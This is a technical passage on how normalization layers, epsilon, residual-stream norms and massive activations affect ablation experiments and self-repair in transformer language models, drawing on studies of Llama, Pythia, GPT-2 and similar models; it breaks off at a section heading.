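The norm also rises from layer to layer in trained models, as Gupta and colleagues recorded in GPT-J-6B, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B. In GPT-2 XL the growth is close to exponential, at about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, which makes vectors about five times longer. A plausible reason is that each sublayer receives only a normalized copy of the stream, without the stream's actual size. It would need that size to cancel existing content, but it can outweigh that content by writing a longer vector. In a few models, though, the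 norm falls over part of the network.

By the middle of the network, ε is practically irrelevant. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, give the median size of a single coordinate as 0.2 in LLaMA2-7B, 0.3 in Mixtral-8x7B and 0.4 in LLaMA2-13B. Half of the coordinates are at least as large as the median, so the RMS can't be less than the median divided by √2. Even for LLaMA2-7B this gives 0.14, about 45 times √ε at ε = 10⁻⁵, and at that size ε changes the normalizer's output by less than 0.03%. (The medians pool all the tokens in a text, so a single unusual token could still have a smaller vector.)

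At an RMS of 0.14, an ablation would have to remove about 98% of the stream's length before the remainder fell below √ε. Removing 90% leaves an RMS of 0.014, which the next normalizer brings back to 98% of full size. So after an ablation in the middle of a model, the next normalizer will almost always enlarge what remains, and its output will hardly ever fade towards zero.

The first position needs separate treatment because massive activations make its vector extremely long. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) reports that its norm peaks at 310 times the usual level at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B and at 11 times at layer 7 of Gemma-3-12B. An average over all positions can therefore make the other vectors look much longer than they are.

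Hang and colleagues also tested the effect of ε directly by training models with 1.5 billion parameters at ε = 10⁻⁵ and at ε = 10⁻¹². The smaller ε lowered the final loss by about 0.001 with standard initial weights and by about 0.038 with much smaller initial weights. In 2,048 dimensions, they estimate that hidden vectors start with an RMS of 0.022 with the standard weights and 0.0005 with the smaller ones. At ε = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives normalized outputs at 99% and 15% of full size, which explains why reducing ε helped more with the smaller weights.

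### Tokens with almost no embedding

The main low-norm exceptions are tokens that hardly ever appeared in the training text. A tokenizer's vocabulary is fixed before training starts, and some of its entries may never occur in that text.

Liu and colleagues searched for embeddings with a length below 10⁻⁶. Many of these belong to entries that no text can produce, such as padding at the end of the table, so they converted each candidate to text and back and kept only those that came back as the same token. They found such tokens in 67 of the 291 repositories, including Llama-3.1-8B. Some of these tokens come up in ordinary use, such as fragments of Telugu and Basque words in Nemotron-3-Nano-4B and tags that mark chat turns in Kimi-Linear-48B.

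The cause is weight decay, which multiplies each weight by a number slightly below 1 at every training step. Gradient updates offset the decay for common tokens, but a token that never occurs gets no gradient updates to its input embedding, so the embedding keeps shrinking. This can't happen in models that use one matrix for both input embeddings and output logits, because the softmax over the vocabulary gives every token's embedding a gradient at every step. None of the 101 repositories with a shared matrix had a token with a near-zero embedding, compared with 67 of the 190 with separate matrices.

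Liu and colleagues could check this explanation because OLMoE's training data is public. The model has 251 near-zero embeddings, and none of their tokens occurred in the 364-million-token sample. Of these embeddings, 250 have lengths between 3.23 × 10⁻¹² and 3.50 × 10⁻¹², close to the length expected from the training schedule for an embedding that has only decayed.

An embedding of this length comes out of OLMoE's first normalizer at about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of full size, so it is a naturally occurring version of the zeroed embedding discussed earlier. It can be used to test the derivation that, in Llama-style models, a zero persists at the first position but lasts for only one attention layer at a later position.

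Liu and colleagues tested this on pretrained models by shrinking one embedding in the middle of a sentence and measuring the gradient of the loss with respect to it. This gradient becomes huge if the vector stays below √ε for several layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gradient stayed between 56 and 98 as they reduced the embedding's length r from 1 to 10⁻³⁰, so the vector must have recovered almost at once. When the embedding was at the first position, with no start-of-text token before it, the gradient grew in proportion to 1/r.

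Recovery depends on attention, which models such as Mamba replace with a running summary of the earlier text. They multiply the summary's output by a gate computed from the current token's vector. If that vector is zero, so is the gate, and the layer adds almost nothing, so the vector can remain tiny for many layers. In Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, which starts with several layers of this kind, a near-zero token still had a length of 2 × 10⁻³² after the first layer. When Liu and colleagues forced the first gate open, the length rose to 0.61, well above that model's √(εd) of 0.18.

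A rare token doesn't necessarily have a tiny embedding, though. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) placed every vocabulary item of seven models at the first position and checked whether it developed massive activations. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of them did. In Llama 3 8B, 300 of 128,256 did not. The exceptions were mainly rare characters from scripts with little training text, and their embeddings were still close to their initial values.

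An embedding initialized with a standard deviation of 0.02, a common default, has an RMS of about 0.02. This is well above √ε when ε is 10⁻⁵, so the embedding comes out of the first normalizer at 99% of full size. But its direction is random, and massive activations arise only when a vector points in a particular direction. These tokens may therefore fail to develop massive activations because of their direction rather than their size, and the vocabulary test doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

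### Small embeddings and large gradients

During backpropagation, each normalizer multiplies the gradient by its Jacobian, which is roughly proportional to 1/S, so a small input produces a large gradient. *Spike No More* (2023) derives this for both normalizers and links it to sudden jumps in the loss during training. In its experiments with 350-million-parameter models, the RMSNorm version had loss and gradient spikes at about the same points as the LayerNorm version.

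Some developers scale up the embeddings to avoid this. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) recommend in *YuLan-Mini*, their report on a 2.4-billion-parameter model, that the variance of a normalizer's input shouldn't be far below 1. They multiply their embeddings by 10, and they list two other models, CerebrasGPT and MiniCPM, that use factors of 10 and 12. They also used several other stabilization methods, so the success of the final run can't be attributed to embedding scaling alone.

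An embedding's norm can also be too large. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *DNT* that a very large embedding norm makes the residual stream's norm large at every later layer, which can make the gradients vanish. Their design normalizes the embedding right away, so its scale no longer has to be chosen.

The near-zero tokens show how large the effect can get. If a vector is far below √ε, each normalizer it passes through can multiply the gradient by about 1/√ε. In a transformer this happens once for a token in mid-sentence, because attention restores the vector's size. In a gated model it can happen at layer after layer. Liu and colleagues derive that the gradient then grows like

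√(εd) / r

up to a ceiling set by the layers that come before the first attention layer. The formula has a simple interpretation. A vector of length r has to grow by a factor of √(εd)/r before ε stops dominating, and the gradient picks up the same factor on the way back. In Nemotron-3-Nano-4B the gradient reached about 10³⁵.

Gradients of this size can halt learning without any error message. Training software normally computes the gradient's norm by summing the squares of all its entries in 32-bit arithmetic, then divides the gradient by the norm if the norm is too large. The square of any entry above 1.84 × 10¹⁹ overflows this format, so the norm becomes infinite and dividing by it sets every gradient in the batch to zero. When Liu and colleagues continued Nemotron's training on Telugu text, about 20% of the steps lost their updates in this way.

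Small vectors can sometimes help training, however. Hang and colleagues drew initial weights with a standard deviation of 1/d instead of the usual 1/√d, and the loss improved at every model size they tried. The improvement shrank from about 0.05 for a model with 100 million parameters to 0.003 for one with 1.5 billion. They attribute this partly to ε, which hides the difference in scale, and partly to stronger attention sinks. Their remedy is to lower ε to 10⁻¹², which lets the normalizer's sensitivity reach as much as a million times the largest gain. Hu and colleagues instead wanted inputs large enough to keep that sensitivity low, because they were trying to keep training stable at a high learning rate, whereas Hang and colleagues mainly measured the final loss.

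### What happens to a disturbance near zero

Gradients describe infinitesimal changes, but Buehlmaier also tracked how finite perturbations pass through a small network. This is the most direct measurement of sensitivity near zero.

Buehlmaier's network is a looped transformer, which applies the same block of weights repeatedly. At each iteration it keeps a fraction of its previous state, adds the block's output, and feeds the original input in again. It uses LayerNorm, has a width of 32 and processes 16 tokens at a time. Buehlmaier first ran the loop until it reached a fixed point, a state that further iterations leave unchanged. He then multiplied the input to the normalizers by factors as small as 0.003. At each scale he computed the block's local sensitivity, the largest factor by which the block can amplify a small change in its input.

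The sensitivity ranged from 0.24 to 981, but its product with the smallest spread among the tokens stayed between 2.2 and 4.2, so the sensitivity was roughly 3 divided by the smallest spread. (Buehlmaier's definition of spread includes ε, which makes it the scale S.) The smallest spread matters because LayerNorm normalizes each token separately, so a single token with a tiny spread can make the whole block sensitive even when the average spread looks normal.

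At a spread of 0.004, he added small perturbations and let the loop continue. The perturbations grew by a factor of up to 147 over the next eight iterations, but every trajectory he tested eventually returned to its original fixed point.

In a further run he shrank only the state and left the re-injected input at its natural size. The spread then couldn't fall below about 0.8, and the sensitivity levelled off near 4. Similarly, when an ordinary ablation removes one write, the others usually keep the normalizer's input far from zero.

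The recovery is less likely to carry over to ordinary models. In the loop, the same block acts on the state repeatedly and pulls it back to the fixed point. An ordinary transformer has a limited number of layers, each with its own weights, and computes the logits straight after the last one. A disturbance still growing at the last layer therefore directly affects the prediction.

The experiment is also tiny. Language models have widths in the thousands, and there is no reason to expect the factor of 147 in any of them. The inverse relation between sensitivity and spread is better supported, because for the normalizer itself it follows from the formula at any width.

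### Rounding errors at nearly full size

Near zero, a normalizer enlarges rounding errors along with everything else. This can spoil an ablation that should have produced an exact zero.

Bfloat16 has eight significant binary digits, so neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart. Suppose two writes add 0.75 and 0.50390625 to the same coordinate, which starts at 0. Their sum, 1.25390625, is halfway between two bfloat16 numbers and rounds to 1.25. Subtracting both writes then leaves −0.0039 instead of 0. Errors vary across coordinates, and their RMS is around 0.002 for coordinates of about size 1.

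That sounds negligible, but with ε = 10⁻⁶ RMSNorm returns

0.002 / √(0.002² + 10⁻⁶) ≈ 0.89

or 89% of full size. With ε = 10⁻⁵ it is still 53%. The next layer then receives a vector of almost normal length that consists entirely of rounding errors, while the researcher believes it received zeros.

A researcher can reduce these errors by leaving the writes out of the sum instead of subtracting them afterwards, or by keeping the whole stream in 32 bits. In 32 bits the errors are around 3 × 10⁻⁸, and RMSNorm with ε = 10⁻⁶ returns them at about 0.003% of full size. PyTorch's *rms norm* code converts its input to 32 bits, normalizes it and converts it back, but this doesn't help because the errors are already in the input. The problem mostly disappears when a substantial part of the stream remains after the ablation, because the errors are small compared with what is left.

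A larger ε also limits how much a normalizer can amplify rounding errors. In *Numerical Fragility in Transformers*, Baek tested this on GPT-2 without any ablation. He trained the model in 32-bit precision on a standard text dataset, ran a 16-bit copy alongside it, and measured the relative difference between their final hidden states (the "mismatch"). A controller estimated each layer's contribution to the mismatch and raised ε only in layers where that contribution was large and came mainly from LayerNorm.

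Baek compared this with two other ways of choosing layers, each with the same budget of 24 changes to ε. The results are averages over three runs:

| How the controller chose layers | Times a mismatch set in | Final mismatch | Worst mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large contribution, mainly from LayerNorm | 10.67 | 0.001243 | 0.00314 |
| Large contribution from any cause | 10.67 | 0.001221 | 0.00571 |
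| At random | 11.67 | 0.001284 | 0.00849 |

Selective raising of ε lowered the final mismatch by only about 3% on average compared with choosing layers at random, and choosing layers by their total contribution did slightly better. Selective raising helped much more with the worst mismatch, which was less than half of what random choice gave. Raising ε in every layer did worse than selective raising on both the final and the worst mismatch.

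Baek limits his conclusions to GPT-2 and LayerNorm. The experiment also doesn't establish that the spread σ of GPT-2's vectors came close to √ε. The controller treats a layer as epsilon-dominated if σ²/ε, multiplied by the model's width and the rounding precision, is below 1. With 32-bit precision, a layer of GPT-2's width can meet this condition even when σ is a hundred times larger than √ε.

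## Zeroing attention heads and layers

Zeroing an attention head or a layer in the middle of a trained model nearly always leaves a stream whose scale is far above √ε, so epsilon barely affects the result. However, the final normalizer usually divides by a smaller scale, which makes everything left in the stream contribute more to the logits. Because their inputs are normalized, the layers after the edit still write vectors of roughly their usual length, and these change the shortened stream's direction more than they would have changed the original's.

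### When removing a write shortens the stream

Let h be the stream with the write w in it. If nothing else changes, removing w leaves a vector with squared length

‖h − w‖² = ‖h‖² − 2 h·w + ‖w‖²

Removing a write w from the stream h leaves a shorter vector whenever h·w is greater than ‖w‖²/2. This is always true when w is perpendicular to the rest of the stream, because then h·w equals ‖w‖². For LayerNorm, h and w stand for the vectors with their means subtracted.

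How much the scale falls depends heavily on the direction of the zeroed write. Zeroing a write perpendicular to the rest of the stream lowers the scale by 2% if the write has about 20% of the stream's length, whereas a write that points the same way as the stream needs only 2% of its length to have the same effect.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that such alignment is common, because different components often have similar outputs. It should be strongest where a head clearly predicts the correct next token, since other components are probably predicting it too. A replacement from an unrelated text is unlikely to point the same way, so resample ablation doesn't usually restore the lost length.

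Replacing an activation with an opposing value can enlarge the residual stream instead of shrinking it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied models that judge statements true or false. They took the one or two neurons that contribute most to the verdict and moved their activations towards the values from a matched statement with the opposite truth value, going as far as four times the difference in some runs. On true statements at the largest setting, the RMS at the final normalizer rose by about 12% in Qwen2.5-7B, where they changed two neurons, and fell by about 14% in Llama-3-8B, where they changed one. A small opposing change shortens the stream, but the stream's squared length also includes a term that grows with the square of the change, so a large enough change lengthens it. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. However,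 they expect deletion to shrink the stream and don't extend this result to it.

### What happens to the correct token's logit

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* is the main study of this rescaling. Self-repair means that ablating a component changes the output by less than the component's direct effect, because later parts of the model partly compensate. Rushing and Nanda found that the final normalizer contributes to self-repair, although they had expected later attention heads and MLPs to account for nearly all of it.

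They tested several Pythia models, GPT-2 small and medium, and Llama-7B on text from The Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia. They generally used a million tokens for the Pythia and GPT-2 models and fewer for Llama-7B. They ablated one head at a time, mostly by resampling, and recorded the logit of the correct next token. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they first shifted the logits at each position to average zero.

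Self-repair is then the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect (DE):

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

If a head had a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the correct logit by only 0.2, self-repair is about 0.3.

Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens. Rushing and Nanda therefore averaged over the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was highest. This selects tokens where the head helps the prediction. Their argument about alignment implies that it also favours tokens where removing the head changes the scale more than usual.

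In Pythia models, the last MLP runs in parallel with the last-layer attention heads, so only the final LayerNorm can respond when one of those heads is removed. In GPT-2, the last MLP reads the stream after the last attention layer has written to it, so it can respond too. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair among the last-layer heads of Pythia-1B, which must come from the change in LayerNorm's scale.

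The size of the effect follows from the definition of the logit. Let S be the final scale in the intact run and S′ the scale after ablation. The ablation adds ΔDE to the correct logit as measured at the old scale, and the normalizer then divides by S′ instead of S:

logit′ = (S/S′) · (logit + ΔDE)

Subtracting the original logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

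The first term is the growth of the existing logit. The second is the lost direct effect, slightly enlarged. The same formula holds for RMSNorm.

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.25 of it, and removing the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.25) = −0.255, so the logit rises by 0.045 even though the head's direct contribution was positive. With these numbers, any last-layer head with a direct effect below about 0.29 would look harmful if judged by this logit alone.

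The prediction hasn't improved, though. Suppose a rival token has a logit of 13 and the head has no direct effect on it. The rival's logit rises by 0.02 × 13 = 0.26, so the correct token's lead shrinks by 0.215. The final normalizer multiplies all the logits by the same factor, which sharpens the distribution but can't by itself change which token ranks first. LayerNorm's β can cause small exceptions because it adds a fixed amount to each logit that doesn't scale. The effect of rescaling therefore depends on the score used. It changes a single token's logit in proportion to the logit itself, changes a difference between two logits in proportion to the gap, and barely affects top-choice accuracy.

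Rushing and Nanda measured the scale directly for head 2 in layer 11 of Pythia-160M, written L11H2, which is in the last layer. On the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest, the scale fell on this share of tokens:

| Replacement | Tokens on which the scale fell |
|---|---|
| Resample | 90.66% |
| Mean | 98.75% |
| Zero | 100% |

Zeroing another helpful last-layer head of the same model sometimes raised the correct logit, as in the worked example. (The text calls this head L11H10, the caption L11H0.) Rushing and Nanda picked both heads because they show the effect well, so the percentages may not be typical.

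Zeroing also doesn't always change the scale more than other replacements do. In GPT-2 small, it did for L11H3, but for another last-layer head all the replacements had similar effects. That head's number is also inconsistent, given as L11H11 in the text and L11H10 in the caption. The formula explains how both results can occur, because the change in scale depends on how much of the stream's length the head's write supplied and how much the replacement puts back.

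### How much self-repair comes from the final normalizer

Rushing and Nanda put the normalizer's contribution at around 30%. They describe this as a share of self-repair in their introduction and discussion, but as a share of the head's direct effect in their results and appendix. These are different quantities. If a head has a direct effect of 1 and the model restores 0.5, of which 0.3 comes from the normalizer, the normalizer restores 30% of the direct effect and accounts for 60% of the self-repair. The share of direct effect is the safer reading because it is what their calculation gives.

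Even this share is hard to interpret. They calculated it separately for each token and limited it to between 0 and 100%, because the raw ratios were extremely large in both directions. An average of 30% could mean that the normalizer restores 30% of the direct effect on every token, or that it restores all of it or more on three tokens in ten and nothing on the rest. They acknowledge that their figure can partly be read the second way. They call the number directional and don't treat it as a precise estimate.

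In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by reporting the normalizer's contribution in logits. They gave six Pythia models sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Their score was the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. They then removed heads that attend to the right name and raise its logit, choosing enough heads for a combined direct effect of about 0.8 logits. They zeroed most of these heads completely, but only weakened the last one when zeroing whole heads would have missed the target. They tested each model on 2,000 new sentences.

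The second and third columns below are their measurements. The two shares follow from their data.

| Model | Direct effect removed | Restored by the final normalizer | Share of direct effect | Share of all self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | 0.120 | 15% | 14% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.795 | 0.045 | 6% | 4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | 0.028 | 4% | 4% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.888 | 0.065 | 7% | 16% |
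| Pythia-6.9B | 0.829 | 0.009 | 1% | 3% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.049 | 6% | 18% |

All these shares are well below 30%, however one reads that figure. Part of the reason is that the score is the difference between the two names' logits, which was only about 4 to 5 in the intact models. A 2% rescaling therefore adds less than 0.1 to the score, whereas it would add 0.3 to a single logit of 15. Solving the formula for the final scale, using the values in the table, gives a scale roughly 0.3% to 3% smaller than in the intact model.

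Even a small rescaling can change the sign of a result. In Pythia-410M, the score rose by 0.067 after the ablation, so the model appeared to do slightly better without heads that had been helping it. Without the 0.120 contributed by the normalizer, the score would have fallen by 0.053. Most of the remaining self-repair came from two heads that normally lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict. They lowered it less after the ablation, which restored 0.583 logits.

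Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues zeroed increasing numbers of these heads in GPT-2 XL. The final normalizer never restored more than 0.21 logits, and its contribution became slightly negative beyond about 140 heads. Because the average score was still positive at that point, the negative contribution suggests that the final stream had become longer than in the intact model. The length formula above applies only if nothing else changes, but after so many deletions the remaining components write quite different vectors.

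These figures cover only the final normalizer. The normalizers between the edit and the final one also rescale their inputs, which changes what later heads and MLPs write. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) froze the scale at every LayerNorm in GPT-2 small and found that heads that take over from ablated ones kept 81% of their extra contribution, so rescaling accounted for a minor part of those heads' compensation.

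### Later writes don't shrink with the stream

The second effect of a removal builds up between the edit and the final normalizer. If the removal shortens the stream without changing its direction, the next normalizer returns the same vector as before, up to ε, and the next sublayer writes what it would have written in the intact model. But the sublayer adds this write to a shorter stream, so the write makes up a larger share of the result.

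A write of length 10 perpendicular to the stream turns a stream of length 100 by arctan(10/100), or 5.7 degrees, and a stream of length 20 by arctan(10/20), or 26.6 degrees. The next sublayer then receives a stream pointing in a different direction, so its own write changes too.

The same arithmetic gives early layers more influence in intact models. If every write has length 10 and is perpendicular to the others, the stream has length 20 after four writes and 100 after a hundred. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, point out that in an untrained pre-norm model the expected length of a write is the same at every layer, so it is harder for later layers to change the stream's direction. Training could compensate by enlarging the later layers' weights, but weight decay counteracts that growth. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual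 Networks* (2026) likewise attributes the weak influence of deep layers to the growth of the stream's norm.

Csordás and colleagues checked how far this holds in Llama 3.1 70B by dividing the length of each layer's write by the length of the residual stream it is added to. The ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half of the network, so the writes there grew roughly in proportion to the stream. It dropped sharply around the middle and rose again in the last few layers. Assuming a fixed write length is therefore too simple for the first half of this network, but it captures the direction of the change in the second half.

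They also measured whether each layer's write points along the stream or against it. Some early layers mostly reinforced the stream, the rest of the first half tended to write partly against it, and layers from the middle onwards mostly reinforced it again. By the length formula, removing a layer that reinforces the stream shortens it more than removing a perpendicular write of the same length. Removing one that partly cancels the stream shortens it less, or even lengthens it. Judging from these average directions in the intact model, deleting a layer in the first half may have a different immediate effect on the scale from deleting one in the second half.

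The effect on later writes should be greatest near the bottom of the network, where a single write can outweigh everything below it. Suppose the embedding has length 1, the first layer writes a vector of length 10, and ten more layers write vectors of length 5, all perpendicular to one another. Zeroing the first layer then has these effects, provided the later layers go on writing the same vectors:

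| | Intact | First layer zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Stream length entering the second layer | 10.05 | 1 |
| Angle by which the second layer turns it | 26° | 79° |
| Stream length at the final normalizer | 18.7 | 15.8 |

The final scale falls by only 15%, while the scale at the second layer falls by 90%. Checking only the final normalizer would therefore suggest that the ablation barely changed the stream's size. The table also understates the disturbance because it assumes that later layers keep writing the same vectors, which they wouldn't. The second layer now reads the embedding at full size, whereas the embedding normally makes up a tenth of the length of that layer's input.

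### Zeroing whole layers

Researchers remove a whole layer either by passing its input straight to the next layer or by setting all its weights and biases to zero. In a pre-norm model the two are equivalent, since a layer with zeroed weights adds nothing to the stream. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) uses the second method to find the layers that matter most for mathematical problems. However, its equation gives the zeroed layer's output as LayerNorm(h), which would be correct for a post-norm layer but not for a pre-norm one. An extra normalizer in the stream would reset the stream's norm. The paper tracks how representations change across layers with a measure of shared information, which doesn't capture that norm.

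Csordás and colleagues skipped each layer of Llama 3.1 70B in turn and measured how much every later layer's write changed, relative to its original length. Their main experiments used ten math word problems. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later writes much more than skipping one in the second half, though layers in both halves mattered about equally for the prediction at the current position. When they skipped second-half layers only at earlier positions, the computations at later positions hardly changed.

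Lost content could explain this. But an early deletion also changes the stream's direction and scale more, because the stream is smaller there, and that would also change every later write. The experiment's measure counts both kinds of change. It is also a maximum over all tokens and prompts, so one unusual position can determine the value for a pair of layers. Csordás and colleagues plot norms from the intact model, which don't show how far the scale fell after each skip.

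Loss measurements show a similar pattern across many more models. In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) bypassed each layer of a range of models and recorded how much the loss increased. In transformers, the increases were concentrated in layers near the input, and Qwen3-8B had a large spike at the first layer. The largest transformers they tested, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, also had the largest increases in early layers.

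Bypassing the first layer doesn't bring the stream close to zero in most models, because the embedding remains. The second layer's normalizer receives the same vector that the first layer's would have, and for an ordinary embedding its output is nearly full size. But the second layer's input lacks everything the first layer would have added, including all information from other positions. The embedding also makes up a different proportion of that input than it did in training. Both problems begin at the second layer, and a rise in loss can't show how much each contributed.

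Abbes and colleagues ran the same test on Mamba-type models, where the first layer accounted for a much smaller share of the damage. These models also add each layer's output to a residual stream and normalize what the next layer reads, so this arrangement alone doesn't produce a spike in damage at the first layer. The difference could lie in what the first layer computes, or in how large its output is compared with the embedding. Measuring the norms of the embedding and the first layer's output in both kinds of model would show whether the second explanation is plausible.

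*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment that shows how the next layer responds to a missing write. In five of the seven model families examined, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' writes was about −0.2. The effect was absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, and in OLMo it developed during training.

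They then varied how much of a layer's write the next layer could read, from none to twice the normal amount. The next layer's opposition to the write grew nearly linearly with that amount. When the write was completely removed, the next layer instead wrote partly in the direction of the missing vector, most clearly in the early layers. So a zeroed layer can lose less of its contribution than the length formula implies, because the next layer would have cancelled some of it anyway and may now supply some of it.

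Patrawala and colleagues describe the response by cosine similarity, which ignores length. A positive value shows that the next layer's write points partly in the missing direction, but not how much of the missing length it restores. They also caution that removing a write completely puts the model in a state that doesn't occur in normal use. The compensation may therefore have a different cause from the ordinary cancelling. One possible cause is changed normalization, since the next layer receives a stream with a different scale as well as a missing component. Recording S at that layer's normalizers with and without the write would measure this change, and the model already computes S on every run.

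## Zeroing massive activations in trained models

Zeroing massive activations can change the final normalizer's scale at one position by a factor of ninety, because two of the several thousand coordinates account for nearly all of the residual stream vector's length there. By comparison, the scale usually changes by a few percent when a single attention head is zeroed.

### Where they occur

Sun, Chen and colleagues call a coordinate a massive activation if its absolute value exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median absolute value in the same layer's output. In a short text, LLaMA2-7B has at most four massive activations among about 40,000 coordinates. At one layer, the four largest absolute values were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, and the fifth was 157.

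In this model, massive activations occur only in dimensions 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first period or line break. A text with neither a period nor a line break has only two, both at the first token. The two largest values therefore belong to the same vector. The sizes are consistent with this, since 2,622 is 1.69 times 1,547 and 802 is 1.68 times 477, as expected if each position has a pair of values in a fixed ratio.

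In LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2, only the first token has massive activations. In Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-70B they also occur at punctuation and at some words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of".

The values of the massive activations hardly depend on the text. Over 100 sequences, the two largest in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,556.8 and −1,507.0, with standard deviations of about 5.5% of those averages. The two largest in LLaMA2-13B averaged −1,277.5 and −787.8, with standard deviations of about 1%. A median-sized coordinate in LLaMA2-7B averaged 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3.

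### How a few blocks create and cancel them

Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced massive activations through seven Llama and Qwen models. They count each attention layer and each MLP as one block, so layer 2 consists of blocks 3 and 4. In every model, one or two early blocks write the huge values and one or a few late blocks write values of about the same size with the opposite sign:

| Model | Number of blocks | Creating blocks | Cancelling blocks |
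|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

The blocks in between add only a hundredth to a thousandth as much to these coordinates. The values persist through most of the network because the residual stream is a sum and none of these blocks cancels them.

The main creating blocks are MLPs of the gated kind that Llama uses. For the tokens in question, SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged, so the MLP's output in a massive coordinate k is approximately quadratic:

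output_k ≈ λ_k (s · z)²

Here z is the normalized input and λ_k is a large constant. The massive coordinates all nearly share the direction s, so they become massive together and in fixed ratios. Since z has length √d whatever the norm of the residual stream vector, (s · z)² depends only on the angle between z and s.

The first token's vector lines up with s because the token can attend only to itself. The attention layer therefore applies the same linear map to it in every text, and that map turns the vector towards s. Periods and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, so their vectors turn towards s in much the same way.

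Ablating a component before the block that creates massive activations could therefore stop them from forming, just by turning the first token's vector away from s. The resulting damage would make the ablated component seem important, even if its only relevant effect was on that direction.

### From large coordinates to an attention sink

With the average values for LLaMA2-7B, the first token's vector has an RMS of

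√((2,557² + 1,507²) / 4,096) ≈ 46

RMSNorm divides the vector by its root mean square, which gives about 55 and −32 in the two massive coordinates before the gain. The other coordinates shrink to about a fiftieth of their former size. The output is a sparse vector, with more than 99.9% of its squared length in the two massive coordinates.

The same calculation for the pair 802 and 477 gives an RMS of about 15 and normalized absolute values of 55 and 33. The vectors at the first token and at the period are therefore almost the same after normalization, although one was three times as long as the other and they came from different tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured cosine similarities close to 1 among such tokens in Llama 2 7B after the block that creates the massive activations.

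The key at such a position is the key matrix applied to this sparse vector, so it is roughly a fixed combination of two columns of the matrix and barely changes from text to text. Attention heads can learn queries that match it. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that after layer 2 of LLaMA2-7B, many of the attention logits between ordinary tokens are negative, while logits with the massive-activation tokens are slightly positive. Softmax turns that difference into a large share of the attention for the massive-activation tokens. For example, if the first token has a logit of 1 and a hundred others have −5, the first token gets 80% of the attention, which makes it an attention sink.

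The value vector at a sink is nearly constant too. Sun, Chen and colleagues split the attention output at each later position into the part from the sink tokens and the part from all other tokens. The sink part was almost identical across positions and very similar across texts, so it works like a bias term that the architecture doesn't otherwise provide. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) observed in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* that value vectors at sinks tend to be unusually short, as earlier studies had reported. When they are short, a head that puts most of its weight on a sink adds very little to the residual stream.

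### Setting the values to zero

To test whether LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B depend on these values, Sun, Chen and colleagues changed them only in the output of the layer where they first appear, which is layer 2 in the 7B model and layer 4 in the 13B model. The rest of the computation then ran as normal.

They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on Wikipedia articles (WikiText), web text (C4) and books (PG-19). Lower is better, and uniform guessing gives a perplexity equal to the vocabulary size. They also measured average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests without giving the model any examples. The perplexities in this table are for WikiText:

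| | 7B perplexity | 7B accuracy | 13B perplexity | 13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Massive activations set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Massive activations set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing also gave the 7B model infinite perplexity on C4 and PG-19, and it raised the 13B model's perplexity to 5,526 on C4 and 4,759 on PG-19. Setting the values to their means instead never raised perplexity by more than 0.02. Guessing would score about 40% on the five tests, because three offer two answers and the other two usually offer four. Zeroing at most four numbers in the 7B model and two in the 13B model therefore left both no better than chance on these tests.

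As a comparison, Sun, Chen and colleagues zeroed the same number of median-sized coordinates, and performance didn't drop. This rules out the idea that changing any few coordinates breaks the network. But the comparison doesn't control for the size of the change, because zeroing a coordinate of 0.2 barely changes the normalizer's scale.

The infinite perplexity may come from numerical overflow in the original evaluation. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on LLaMA2-7B and got a WikiText perplexity of about 8,100, which is still a complete failure.

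### What the edit does to the normalizer's input

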